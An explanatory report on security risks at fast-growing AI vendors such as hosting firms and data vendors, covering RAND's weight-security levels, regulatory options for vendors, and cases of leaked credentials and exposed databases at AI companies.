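# Security at fast-growing AI startups and the risk to model weights and training data

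## What young AI firms hold, and how its protection is graded

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which are learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run or alter the model without the owner's involvement. Frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, do only part of the work of building and running a model. Data vendors recruit people to write, label or grade training examples. Hosting firms run models for customers on machines they own or rent, and often fine-tune the models, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Cloud providers own most of the machines. These companies and their own suppliers make up the vendor chain, and many of them are only a few years old.

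*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), sets out five grades of protection for the model weights of frontier developers. People disagree about whether younger firms should have to meet the same grades, and the answer depends a good deal on what those firms hold.

### One model's path through the chain

A developer training a base model regularly saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. A late checkpoint is already a working model. The developer therefore has many copies of the weights from different stages of training, along with the training datasets, the code, and the credentials, such as passwords and keys, that give access to all of these. Researchers, engineers and automated jobs can reach them. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that some researchers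 at AI labs still had weights on their laptops.

A company whose base model is weak on contracts may pay a data vendor for examples, such as a clause with a lawyer's reading of it, or two answers and a note of which is better. The vendor then holds the examples, the instructions explaining what the customer wants the model to learn, and the identity and payment details of the people who did the work. Its staff, contractors and software suppliers can see much of this. It normally has no weights, though its workers may query a model through an interface. The instructions can still be worth stealing because they may reveal algorithmic insights, the know-how about training and design. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats this know-how as an asset in its own right.

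Fireworks AI, founded in 2022, is a typical hosting firm. Its customers pick an open model or upload their own, fine-tune it on their data and serve it to their users, according to Bordeaux's (2026) company profile, *Fireworks AI*. A fine-tune is often a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the base model behaves without copying or retraining the whole model. One customer, the contact-centre company Cresta, runs thousands of adapters on a single base model. Customers can share machines or pay for dedicated ones. The host therefore has base weights, adapters, the datasets used to train the adapters, and billing records. It may also have prompts and outputs, unless the customer has arranged zero data retention, under which the host stores neither after answering.

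A host can have access to customer data that it doesn't store on its own servers. Intruders broke into Fireworks in October 2026, and *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) collects three customers' accounts of what the company's credentials could open. Uber had built Fireworks a cloud environment that contained driver's licence data. Cursor, which makes an AI coding editor, had given Fireworks a key to a store of agent traces, the records of what an AI agent read, wrote and did in a session. Some of those traces contained further credentials in plain text. Notion found transcripts of its users' AI chats among the exposed data. An inventory of Fireworks' own servers would have missed at least the Uber and Cursor data.

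The cloud provider sits beneath the host. Sacra's *Fireworks Cloud GPU Dependency* describes a company that sells fast computation on scarce hardware it doesn't own, and Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that an outside provider hosted the company's development machines as well. The provider's administrators control the buildings and the hardware. Encrypting the weights on disk gives limited protection, because a machine ordinarily has to decrypt them to run them.

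In practice the links overlap. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor built its coding model, Composer 2, from Kimi K2.5, a base model with public weights. Cursor trained it on more code and then used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. According to a commentary, *cursor composer 2 report deep dive*, the training used graphics processors in three regions, and Cursor kept sending updated weights through Amazon's ordinary S3 storage service to Fireworks, which ran the model's practice attempts. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* likewise lists frequent synchronisation of large model states across clusters among the needs of such training. Copies of Cursor's weights were therefore held at Cursor, in rented storage and at Fireworks, and new copies followed as training continued.

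An intruder somewhere along this chain might copy model weights, steal training data, take personal and billing records, or use a stolen key to run a model at someone else's expense without copying its weights. The word "breach" covers all four, but the harm they cause differs greatly.

### Three kinds of weights

Even "theft of weights" is too broad a category, since the theft that worries governments is of closed frontier weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids that expense but still has to pay to run the model, which RAND put in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but a capable one might infer it from the weights. Thiergart points out that the thief can also remove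 the safety training. Much of the harm then falls on people who had no dealings with the developer.

A startup's own model is mostly a commercial asset. If a rival gets it, the startup loses its lead and perhaps its business, but whether anyone else should worry depends on what the model can do. Cursor's Composer 2 is such an asset even though its base model is public, because much of its value comes from what Cursor added.

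Young AI firms also hold customers' fine-tunes of models whose weights are already public. Anyone can download the base model for free, and RAND says that once a model is public, there is no longer value in securing particular copies of it. A thief gains only the difference between the base and the tuned version. For a contract-reading adapter, that may be months of lawyers' work, which matters to the company that paid for it and to hardly anyone else.

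Hosts like Fireworks probably hold far more of the last two kinds than of the first. Fireworks said in July 2026 that 95% of the tokens it served came from models specialised on customer data, a figure Bordeaux repeats. The figure measures traffic, not the number of models, and doesn't show how many customers had uploaded closed weights of their own. But it suggests that a rule written for frontier weights would mostly apply to something else at such a firm.

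### How RAND built its grades

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies. The rest came mainly from national security, the security industry and independent AI research. Hosting firms and data vendors do not appear as a group.

The team sorted attack operations into five classes by the people, time and money involved. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, and a system reaches a level if it can likely thwart operations of that class. The figures below are from the 2024 report, as reproduced by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

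| Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 |
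| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of these operations. It thought nobody could reach SL5 in 2024.

The next step was a list of 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories are familiar computer security: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. One covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation, in which the attacker trains a copy on the model's answers. The others are indirect access to data or networks (eavesdropping, for example), physical entry, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which ranges from bribery to placing a candidate in a job. Several entries seem especially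 relevant to young vendors, including "Exploitation of exposed credentials", "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" and, under supply chain attacks, "vendors with access to information".

The experts then scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, against an average technology company with only basic defences. The team assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it stops. They adjusted the results over several rounds with the experts, so the levels reflect informed judgment. The experts agreed strongly on SL1 and SL2, and less on the details of SL3. They disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would hold against everybody, and others thought nothing would seriously slow a top-priority state operation. Arguments about young firms mostly concern the lower levels, where the scheme has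 the most expert support.

### What the lower levels ask for

SL1 is ordinary good practice. The company encrypts its weights, logs who opens them, requires two-factor authentication for sensitive access, and installs software updates within about two weeks. Its security team may be a single person.

SL2 requires companies to store weights only on servers, never on laptops, and to keep the encryption keys in a dedicated management system. Staff need a physical security key to access anything sensitive. An accredited outside firm must test the defences, and a qualified team, in-house or hired, must be on call around the clock. RAND warns that SL2 does not address insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a system at this level.

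SL3 adds protection against insiders. Even authorised staff may no longer read the weights directly. They must work through a narrow interface, on an isolated network, or in an environment that caps how much data can leave it. RAND's example of a cap is 400 kilobytes an hour. A trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up about 500 gigabytes, so copying all of it out at that rate would take well over a century. RAND advises a large safety margin, since part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. SL3 also requires two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and the company to run an insider threat programme with background checks.

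RAND restricts how companies store and make copies but sets no fixed number. SL2 allows untracked copies inside the company's network, provided each one meets the rules and the company either blocks stray copies or regularly searches for them. SL3 allows copies in only a small number of centrally managed locations. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy, and no more than 20 people may have the ability to make one.

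The requirements for third parties also get stricter from SL2 to SL3. Under SL2, the security team reviews every new supplier, and suppliers must meet the company's own security requirements. Under SL3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must have security as strong as the company's. SL3 also includes a stricter rule: "No third-party service has access to the weights." RAND does allow weights in a cloud, provided that they are on a network dedicated to sensitive data and on machines that no other organisation shares.

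Cursor sent Composer 2's weights to an outside host throughout training. This is an efficient way to build a coding model, but on a plain reading it fails SL3 however well the host behaves. Hosting on shared machines fails too. RAND aimed these rules at weights whose theft would be serious, so a coding model with a public base may well fall outside them. But SL3 leaves little room for hosting firms as they now work, and anyone who wants to apply the scheme to them has to specify which parts they mean.

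### From RAND's levels to a "frontier standard"

RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", but they have become a common reference. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, a commitment in its own safety policy, is meant to stop criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, non-targeted techniques, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). That list roughly matches RAND's OC3, so "frontier standard" in practice means something near SL3. Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some much lower. This estimate is one well-placed person's impression and is eighteen months old.

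The level definitions have not changed since 2024. RAND's June 2024 revision corrected formatting and added to an appendix. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses the five levels unchanged. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do too, except that they rename them WSL1 to WSL5 to make room for a parallel set covering algorithmic insights. Most of the new work concerns the top of the scale. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who had led the RAND study, proposed a national effort to reach that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed draft controls, including a flow-down rule that requires suppliers to pass security requirements on to their subcontractors. Its design cuts the protected network off from all outside networks, which a firm that serves customers over the internet could hardly copy.

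The attacker classes are more outdated than the levels because they equate skill with people and budgets. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that AI available in April 2026 made offensive hacking far more accessible to people without special expertise than the models of 2025 had. Someone with $1,000 and a few days may now be more capable than the OC1 class assumes. If so, a firm that stops at SL1 has less protection than that level offered in 2024.

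### Why growth strains security

According to Bordeaux, Fireworks grew from about 1,000 business customers in July 2024 to more than 10,000 by November 2025, while its daily traffic rose from 140 billion tokens to 10 trillion. Bordeaux also reports that it had 304 employees in August 2026. Growth like this makes security harder even for a careful company. Every new engineer is another person who may have access, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the risk of algorithmic insights being stolen generally rises with the number of employees and contractors who handle them. A very small firm meets some of RAND's limits on access without trying, but loses that advantage as it hires. New demand also brings new suppliers, each with its own credentials, and a company short of computing capacity has a strong incentive to sign contracts before reviewing them. Security staff tend to arrive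 late because the early hires build the product. One person is enough for SL1, but round-the-clock cover at SL2 takes a whole rota or a paid outside team. Customers also come to a host for fast answers and quick launches, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the measures that stop capable attackers slow development. Shortcuts that were harmless when a company had few customers can easily remain in place after it has grown.

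Growth also brings money and pressure to improve security. Fireworks raised $1.5 billion in July 2026, and large customers can insist on a SOC 2 report (an auditor's report on a company's security controls) before they sign. RAND observes that companies get a good part of basic protection by using modern cloud platforms. Security will therefore probably lag behind growth rather than be neglected permanently, but customers keep handing over data and keys during that lag.

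## Four answers to whether frontier standards should bind vendors

Governments, developers and customers could respond to that lag in four main ways. They could require every vendor to protect an asset to the standard its owner must meet. They could settle for a minimum set of basic controls for all vendors. Owners could share less with vendors. Or everyone could rely on contracts, liability and vendors' fear of losing customers, without new rules.

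The main published studies address frontier developers and treat vendors as one of the developer's many problems. They offer premises for the four answers more often than they defend one outright. Two imaginary companies help show how the answers differ. One is a hosting firm with 300 staff, about the size of Fireworks. The other is a three-year-old data vendor with 150 employees and 5,000 contractors, who write and grade training examples at home on their own laptops.

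### Protection follows the asset

A stolen copy of a model works equally well whoever it was stolen from, so if a developer guards its weights carefully and a host keeps another copy behind weaker defences, a thief has reason to target the host. RAND points out that a less secure copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security, and that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. It cites a case from outside AI, in which a hacking group based in China used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to get at tens of millions of background-check records held by the US Office of Personnel Management. Since much of the harm from stolen frontier weights would fall on people outside these companies, it seems odd to let the required protection depend on which company holds them.

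RAND comes close to this view with its SL3 rule that suppliers match the company's own security. The rule also requires validation, so a supplier's own assurance isn't enough. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues covers more of the supply chain. It requires developers to pass security terms on to subcontractors and to look into fourth- and fifth-party suppliers, meaning their suppliers' suppliers and the companies that supply those. Developers must also keep an inventory of all suppliers, ranked by how critical each one is, and assess them continuously against the same criteria. The draft acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and the security chief of Fluidstack, which rents out AI computing, but this doesn't mean they endorse all of it.

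Both groups place the duty on the developer, which can't claim the security level unless its suppliers are secure enough. Neither proposes a law that binds vendors directly. American defence contracting has a stronger rule, which *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes in its comparison of seven US security regimes. A standard contract clause imposes cybersecurity requirements on contractors with access to certain defence information, and a separate programme covers classified material. In both cases, access to the information triggers the duty.

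The asset rule's effect on the imaginary host depends almost entirely on what customers upload. If the host holds only fine-tunes of public models, whose owners have no special duties, the rule adds nothing. If a developer bound to SL3 wants the host to serve a closed frontier model, the demands are much greater. RAND's benchmark for SL3 is a security team of two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger. For this firm that means 24 people, or 8% of its staff, and at least one of them must have hands-on experience of state-level attackers. The host would also have to install critical updates on production systems within seven days and put everyone with access to the weights through extensive screening every six months. If the developer had to meet SL4, the team would grow to about 100 people, a third of the company. No host would do that for a single customer unless the customer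 paid for it.

The data vendor is a harder case because RAND's levels cover weights but not training data. One reason RAND gives is that developers often scrape their data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they don't fully control it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues fill part of the gap with parallel levels for algorithmic insights. If the customer's instructions to graders revealed a training method that the customer protects at the third level, the vendor would have to ban personal devices from that work, screen new staff in relevant roles, keep a list of named people allowed into each project and enforce a clean-desk policy. The device ban alone would end the vendor's present way of working. Somebody would also have to decide whether contractors count towards headcount. If they did, the 5% rule for security staff would require more than 250 people, more than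 the vendor's whole permanent workforce.

Still, there is a case for including data. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's inputs among the critical assets, because an attacker could use them to poison the model or plant a backdoor. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) warns that "one-size-fits-all" policy can focus too much on one element of AI data, such as weights, and overlook important questions about the others. A wider rule is awkward when a vendor sells the same dataset to three developers with different security levels. The vendor would presumably have to meet the highest level, and the other two customers would get protection they hadn't asked for.

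Perhaps the best objection to the asset rule is that developers don't meet the higher levels either. If Thiergart's 2025 estimate was about right, most were still moving from SL2 to SL3, and it would be strange to demand more of a 300-person supplier. Defenders can reply that vendors only have to match the developer they work for. A vendor working for an SL2 developer needs SL2, and a host that finds SL3 too expensive can turn the weights down. I think this answers the charge of unfairness, but it also means the rule provides little protection when the owner of the weights is careless.

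The owners also choose what to protect. Thiergart and colleagues let each developer designate which of its models need SL5, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let organisations decide which insights deserve protection. The asset rule therefore depends on someone other than the owner setting the owner's level.

### A floor of basic controls

People who favour a common minimum standard would rather have every vendor do the basics properly. An intruder who finds a working key in public code doesn't need a more sophisticated attack. If most vendors fail at that level, asking them for insider-threat programmes and elite penetration testers seems to add little protection while the basic gaps remain.

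Some expert opinion supports this view. RAND generally recommends that organisations put mature versions of one level's controls in place before investing in the next. Its interviewees disagreed about much, but many independently stressed modern, well-run security foundations, and the others overwhelmingly agreed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the measures at their two lowest levels "security hygiene" and judge that these impose little operational burden. None of these sources proposes a floor for vendors or says that SL3 would be wasted on them; those conclusions are inferred from their premises.

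Mitch and colleagues describe the nearest precedent, the payment card industry. They write that in industries whose members depend on one another, a single "weak link" can compromise the whole system. After widespread card fraud, an industry consortium drew up 12 security requirements for merchants, banks and payment processors. Shared requirements can also change how much firms are willing to spend on security. A host that delays a launch to fix its security may lose the customer to a host that doesn't, and that risk is smaller if both have to meet the same requirements.

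If the floor were set at roughly SL2, it would probably change little at a well-funded host beyond forcing it to finish work it had already started. SL2 requires hardware keys, outside testing and round-the-clock cover. RAND also expects production systems to receive security updates within 21 days and personal devices within seven. The security team must run practice phishing attacks on staff. The company must fund a bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, and tell law enforcement about severe breaches.

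The data vendor would have more to do, mostly because its workforce is large and changes quickly. Under the second insight level of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, it would have to cut off access promptly when a contractor leaves and get back any data the contractor had kept. It could no longer let project managers send confidential grading instructions by text message or personal email. It would have to encrypt and centrally manage the phones and laptops used to handle the material, even if contractors owned them. The vendor could buy most of these controls. RAND thinks small and medium-sized organisations are "probably better served by relying on large and trusted security platforms" than by building their own.

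A floor at SL2 could leave the most valuable assets exposed to insiders and organised criminals. Supporters can answer that very few vendors hold closed frontier weights, and that a floor for all vendors still allows stricter terms for those few.

This is a good answer, but it is weaker than the claim that SL3 would be wasted on vendors. Some SL3 measures help when the basics have failed. For example, a cap on how much data can leave a server still slows a thief who got in with a carelessly exposed key. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, each of which should hold even if the other fails. It is sensible for a host of closed frontier weights to put the basics in place first, and for the owner to wait for the rest of SL3 before sending the weights.

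### Handing vendors less

Vendors can improve their security only as fast as they can hire and rebuild, but an owner can decide immediately to withhold material from them. An intruder can't take from a vendor what it never received, however badly the vendor behaves. Thiergart makes the related argument that developers should look for radical ways to simplify their systems, because more complex systems have more places to attack. Every outside host, storage service and data contractor adds complexity.

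This view has the strongest support in the technical literature. RAND bans third-party access to the weights at SL3. At SL4 it adds a policy that third parties may never enter the protected environment, with instructions to all staff on how to report suspected access, if necessary to the FBI. Thiergart and colleagues confine training, fine-tuning and inference on the most sensitive models to "weight enclaves". Each enclave is on a single site and physically limits outgoing bandwidth, so that the weights can't leave quickly even if every other defence fails. To protect know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation their central principle, so that an insight is held in fewer places and fewer people know all of it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists data minimisation and anonymisation among the measures to consider when collecting and processing training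 data.

This would change the imaginary host's product more than its security budget. The host might install its serving software in the customer's cloud account instead of copying the customer's weights onto its own machines. It would ask for keys that expire within hours and give access to only one data store. Fireworks' customers would have had less to worry about in October 2026 if its credentials had given access to less of what they stored elsewhere.

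The data vendor's graders would log in to the customer's own system, do the work there and take nothing away. The customer would divide a project so that no group of graders saw the whole method. At their fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest making copies expire on a set date and hiding a marker in each copy that identifies who leaked it. The vendor would still handle recruitment and payroll, which involve passports, addresses and bank details. The customer has no say over whether the vendor collects those, so giving the vendor less project data would not protect the 5,000 contractors' personal information.

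It also has an unavoidable limit, because vendors often need access to do the work the customer is paying for. A host must load the weights into memory to run the model, and a lawyer can't grade answers about contracts without seeing the grading instructions. Thiergart, who wants much tighter security, thinks the extreme compartmentalisation typical of government programmes would cause a prohibitive loss of productivity at AI companies.

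Supporters can reply that vendors often get more access than the job needs. RAND describes an interface through which trusted researchers can fine-tune a model without reading its weights. They send in data and receive the output of the model's last layer. They then send back gradients, which are numbers that show how that output should change, and receive the matching gradients for their inputs. RAND had a developer's own researchers in mind, but an outside specialist could presumably work the same way.

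Confidential computing might go further by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware, where only approved code can run. In principle, a host could then run a model that its own staff couldn't copy. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this as the strategic next step, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on the host computer's main processor for part of their isolation, and the commercial designs didn't try to withstand physical attacks. A model owner who rents machines therefore still has to trust anyone with physical access to them.

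The owner of frontier weights bears all the inconvenience of keeping work in-house, while much of the benefit of keeping the weights safe goes to other people. Owners left to themselves will therefore probably hand more work to vendors than is good for everyone else.

### Contracts, liability and lost business

A customer, unlike a legislator, knows what it is sending to a vendor and how badly a leak would hurt. The customer can demand strict terms for a valuable fine-tune, relax them for test data and leave if the vendor lets it down. Vendors know this, and a breach can quickly lose them business, as when Meta paused its work with the data vendor Mercor. On this view, new rules would add costs without adding much knowledge, and small firms would be hit hardest.

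RAND's staffing benchmark shows how that could happen, although it wasn't designed as a rule for startups. It calls for 5% of staff to work in security, with a minimum of 24 people, so companies with fewer than 480 people need more than 5%. A company of 5,000 would need 5% of its workforce in security, the imaginary host 8%, and a 50-person startup nearly half. If a government made such a benchmark compulsory, customers might be left with a choice of three or four giant cloud companies. That would hurt competition and put many companies' assets behind the same few sets of defences.

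Mitch and colleagues weigh parts of this case. They grant that commercial and reputational motives already push frontier developers to protect their property, and that several have voluntarily published security commitments. They warn that strict standards could keep small companies out of the market, slow innovation and help foreign competitors. But they don't conclude that the market is enough. In their comparison, self-regulation with voluntary government help puts the least burden on industry and achieves the least security.

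Governments sometimes work through buyers too. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the US National Security Agency and its partners want their advice to inform what customers ask and require of vendors. The advice covers training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Thiergart suggests rewards instead, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations for developers that reach a given security level. A government could offer hosts the same rewards.

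Under this approach the host would owe whatever its customers negotiated. A bank or a frontier developer might obtain the right to inspect, notice of a breach within a day or two, and compensation without a low cap. A ten-person startup would accept the standard terms. The data vendor is probably in a weaker position than the host because it may depend on a handful of very large customers. If one of them demands managed laptops, the vendor will buy them. The vendor's contractors have far less leverage than its customers, even over what it does with their passports.

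Supporters of this view will find it hardest to explain why a contract would protect people who never signed it. Mitch and colleagues observe that firms may underinvest in security when a breach would hurt outsiders more than the firms themselves. The American electricity industry, for example, ran a voluntary scheme for reliability and security for years, and some companies didn't fully comply. The industry body that ran the scheme eventually asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005.

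A supporter of contracts can answer that the theft of a typical fine-tune hurts only the customer that paid for it, and that customer signed the contract. For frontier weights, courts could make vendors liable to outsiders, and lawmakers could require insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check vendors' security. The argument about fine-tunes is convincing, but the one about frontier weights is much less so. A young company can't pay for a catastrophe, and once the possible damages exceed everything it owns, larger damages don't deter it any further. Requiring insurance would also mean adding a new rule rather than relying on contracts.

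### Which answers fit together

The four views conflict less than they seem to. A rule that protection must follow the asset already relies on contracts, because it is applied to vendors through flow-down clauses. The same rule gives owners a reason to share less with vendors. Once a host charges the full cost of an SL3 team for each closed model it accepts, customers may well decide they need fewer copies.

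Tiers can easily combine a floor for all vendors with requirements that depend on the assets each one holds. Mitch and colleagues sketch a scheme for developers who sell to the US government, with high, medium and low tiers based on the sensitivity of the data and the possible impact. A similar scheme for vendors could put nearly all of them in the lowest tier and reserve the highest for the few that hold the weights of closed frontier models. A company could also protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at the fourth level and its know-how at only the second.

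One remaining disagreement is whether an outside host should have closed frontier weights at all. The asset rule allows this if the host's security matches the owner's, while the strict version of "handing over less" forbids it. RAND appears to support both positions at SL3, but its two provisions are consistent if suppliers with matching security may handle other sensitive material while the weights go to no third-party service. On that reading, RAND is stricter towards hosts than towards data vendors.

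People who trust contracts also disagree with everyone who wants a legal duty, whether that duty sets a minimum standard or holds vendors to the same standard as the owner. A vendor with six security staff can't do everything at once, so someone has to decide whether they spend the next year improving control of keys across the company or building an isolated network for one demanding customer.

Experience in other industries doesn't settle these disputes. Mitch and colleagues couldn't say which of the seven regimes worked best because they found too little public data on how secure the regulated companies were. Much therefore depends on facts about AI vendors.

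### The facts in dispute

- **How common are basic failures at young AI firms?** If they are rare, a compulsory floor mostly adds paperwork. If they are common, customers' contracts haven't been doing the job.
- **Do intrusions at hosts reach model weights?** The case for SL3 at a host depends on a realistic path from a stolen credential to a full copy of a closed model. If intruders mostly find billing records and chat logs, cheaper protections would do more good.
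- **Can a data vendor's files reveal how a frontier model was trained?** If they can, it makes sense to apply the insight levels to data vendors. If the files show little beyond ordinary questions and answers, the contractors' personal data may be the more serious loss.
- **Who attacks these companies?** The answer decides whether a floor at SL2 would stop most of them or whether some vendors need SL3 or more.
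- **What do present rules already cover?** The EU's code of practice and American state laws may bind developers and still miss their suppliers. A new duty is easier to justify where there is a real gap.
- **Do audits work at small firms?** A floor, an asset rule and a careful contract all need some way to check compliance. Mitch and colleagues report that some of the scanning tools used to certify companies under the payment-card standard missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.
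- **How far can owners cut what vendors hold?** If a customer can remove most of the exposure with short-lived keys and prompt deletion, it needs to worry less about the vendor's own defences. If the work itself requires broad access, those defences still matter a great deal.

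## How common are security failures at young AI firms?

Nobody seems to have inspected a random sample of young AI firms to see how often they fail at basic security. The closest thing to a count is a search that the cloud-security company Wiz published in November 2025. It looked for credentials leaked by companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms. According to Wiz's *Exposure Report*, 65% of the companies it analysed, together worth more than $400 billion, had leaked verified secrets on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

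### The search of the Forbes AI 50

GitHub, companies' own security tools and outside firms looking for customers already scan the obvious places, so Wiz concentrated on the less obvious ones. A GitHub repository holds a project's code and a history of every saved change, or commit. If a developer publishes a key by accident and then deletes it, the key is still in the history. Wiz searched the full history of each company's repositories and of their forks, which are copies other people make to work on. It also searched the logs of automated jobs, the short code snippets that GitHub calls gists, and deleted forks, whose contents can remain reachable.

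Wiz then looked at the personal accounts of staff. Some employees list their membership of a company's GitHub organisation publicly. To find others, Wiz started with people who followed the company, named it in their account details or had contributed code to it, and looked for matching accounts on related sites such as Hugging Face, where people share AI models. It confirmed the candidates partly by hand. It had also configured its scanner to recognise AI service keys that ordinary scanners often miss, including those for the hosting firms Fireworks AI and Together AI.

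Wiz doesn't define "verified". In this kind of work, the word usually means that someone has checked that a credential is live, which rules out expired keys and strings that only look like keys. A live credential may not open anything valuable, so a company that leaked one minor key counts the same as one that leaked access to all its models.

The 65% also can't be a share of all 50 companies, since that would be 32.5 companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* presents it that way, but Wiz left out "the few without a GitHub presence", and SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub* likewise limits the result to firms with a GitHub footprint. Wiz gives no exact number. If it excluded fewer than five companies and rounded to the nearest percent, only three results fit: 32 of 49, 31 of 48, or 30 of 46. So 30 to 32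 companies probably had leaks, which is 60% to 64% of the whole list. The exclusion hardly changes the result, but it matters that the count is only around thirty companies.

The few leaks Wiz describes could have led to quite different harms. By far the most serious example was at a company that didn't agree to be named. A deleted fork contained a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 of the company's private models, and anyone who found the token could presumably have copied their weights. Employees had also leaked several keys to Weights & Biases, a service that developers use to record training runs, and Wiz says these exposed the training data of many private models. Wiz doesn't report whether anyone else had used the token or what the 1,000 models were, and a great many of them could have been abandoned experiments or light fine-tunes.

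LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents, had leaked keys to its own monitoring platform. Some of them could be used to manage the company's account there and list its members, which would help an attacker choose whom to deceive. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, had left a key for its top-tier service in a plain-text configuration file. A thief could have used a key like that to run the company's models. Wiz doesn't say how many of the thirty or so companies leaked something that gave access to weights or training data, so the 65% can't be read as the share of AI firms that exposed their models.

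LangChain and ElevenLabs fixed their leaks promptly, but almost half of Wiz's disclosures either failed to reach the company or got no answer. Wiz doesn't say how many firms this involved. Many companies had no official channel for such reports. RAND's SL2 requires a bug-bounty programme, so a company that a well-known security firm can't reach is some way short of that level.

AI companies with a larger presence on GitHub may be more likely to leak secrets, but Wiz hasn't published the company-by-company figures that would show by how much. Wiz had expected that any AI company with a big enough presence would "DEFINITELY" have exposed secrets. The largest company in which it found no leak had 60 public repositories and 28 members, and every company with a larger footprint had leaked something. Wiz thinks the company without a leak probably just manages its secrets well. Small companies on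 GitHub can leak too, as one did with no public repositories and only 14 members.

### Databases with no lock

Some AI companies have left data open to anyone with the address. This is easier to exploit than a leaked key, which someone has to find and then work out what it opens.

Wiz found the best-known example in January 2025 at DeepSeek, a Chinese startup that had suddenly become famous for its R1 reasoning model. Wiz's researchers mapped about 30 of the company's internet-facing addresses and tried some less common network ports. Within minutes they reached a database that required no password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. A visitor could run database commands from a web browser and, depending on the settings, might have been able to read passwords and files elsewhere on the server.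 The researchers say they did no more than list what was there.

DeepSeek secured the database promptly once Wiz told it. The log entries dated from 6 January, and Wiz announced its finding on 29 January, according to Fortune (2025), but neither date shows when the database became public. Wiz reports no evidence that anyone else had accessed it. The harm would have fallen on users and DeepSeek's own systems. Stealing R1's weights would have been pointless because DeepSeek had already published them.

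In October 2026 researchers at the news site Cybernews found a larger store of files in a Microsoft Azure storage bucket that 302.ai had left open to the public. 302.ai is an aggregator that offers many companies' models through one service. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the bucket held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs that contained personal information. *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives a slightly higher total, and *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) also mentions business documents. The chat logs made up less than 1% of the files, so the total number of files is a poor guide to how many people the leak affected. Cybernews didn't confirm any malicious access, but this offers little reassurance because 302.ai may not have kept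 a record of who opened the bucket.

It is often hard to establish how long an exposed data store was open, but there is a minimum for WotNot, a chatbot startup. TechRadar's *AI chatbot builder leaks hundreds of thousands of records online* reports that the company's Google Cloud bucket remained exposed for more than two months after researchers first disclosed the problem. The bucket held 346,381 files, including passports, medical records and CVs. Any company could have made the original mistake, but the delay after a warning suggests that nobody at WotNot was clearly responsible for fixing it.

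Some exposures are hard to attribute to a single company. Chat & Ask AI is a mobile app that passes users' questions to other companies' models. Its maker, Codeway, stored the conversations on Firebase, Google's platform for building apps. 404 Media reported that an independent researcher known as Harry could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, and that he downloaded a sample of a million. Codeway had misconfigured its database, but 404 Media notes that Firebase's defaults make it easy for strangers to register as "authenticated" users. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that Codeway fixed all its apps within hours of hearing from Harry in January 2026.

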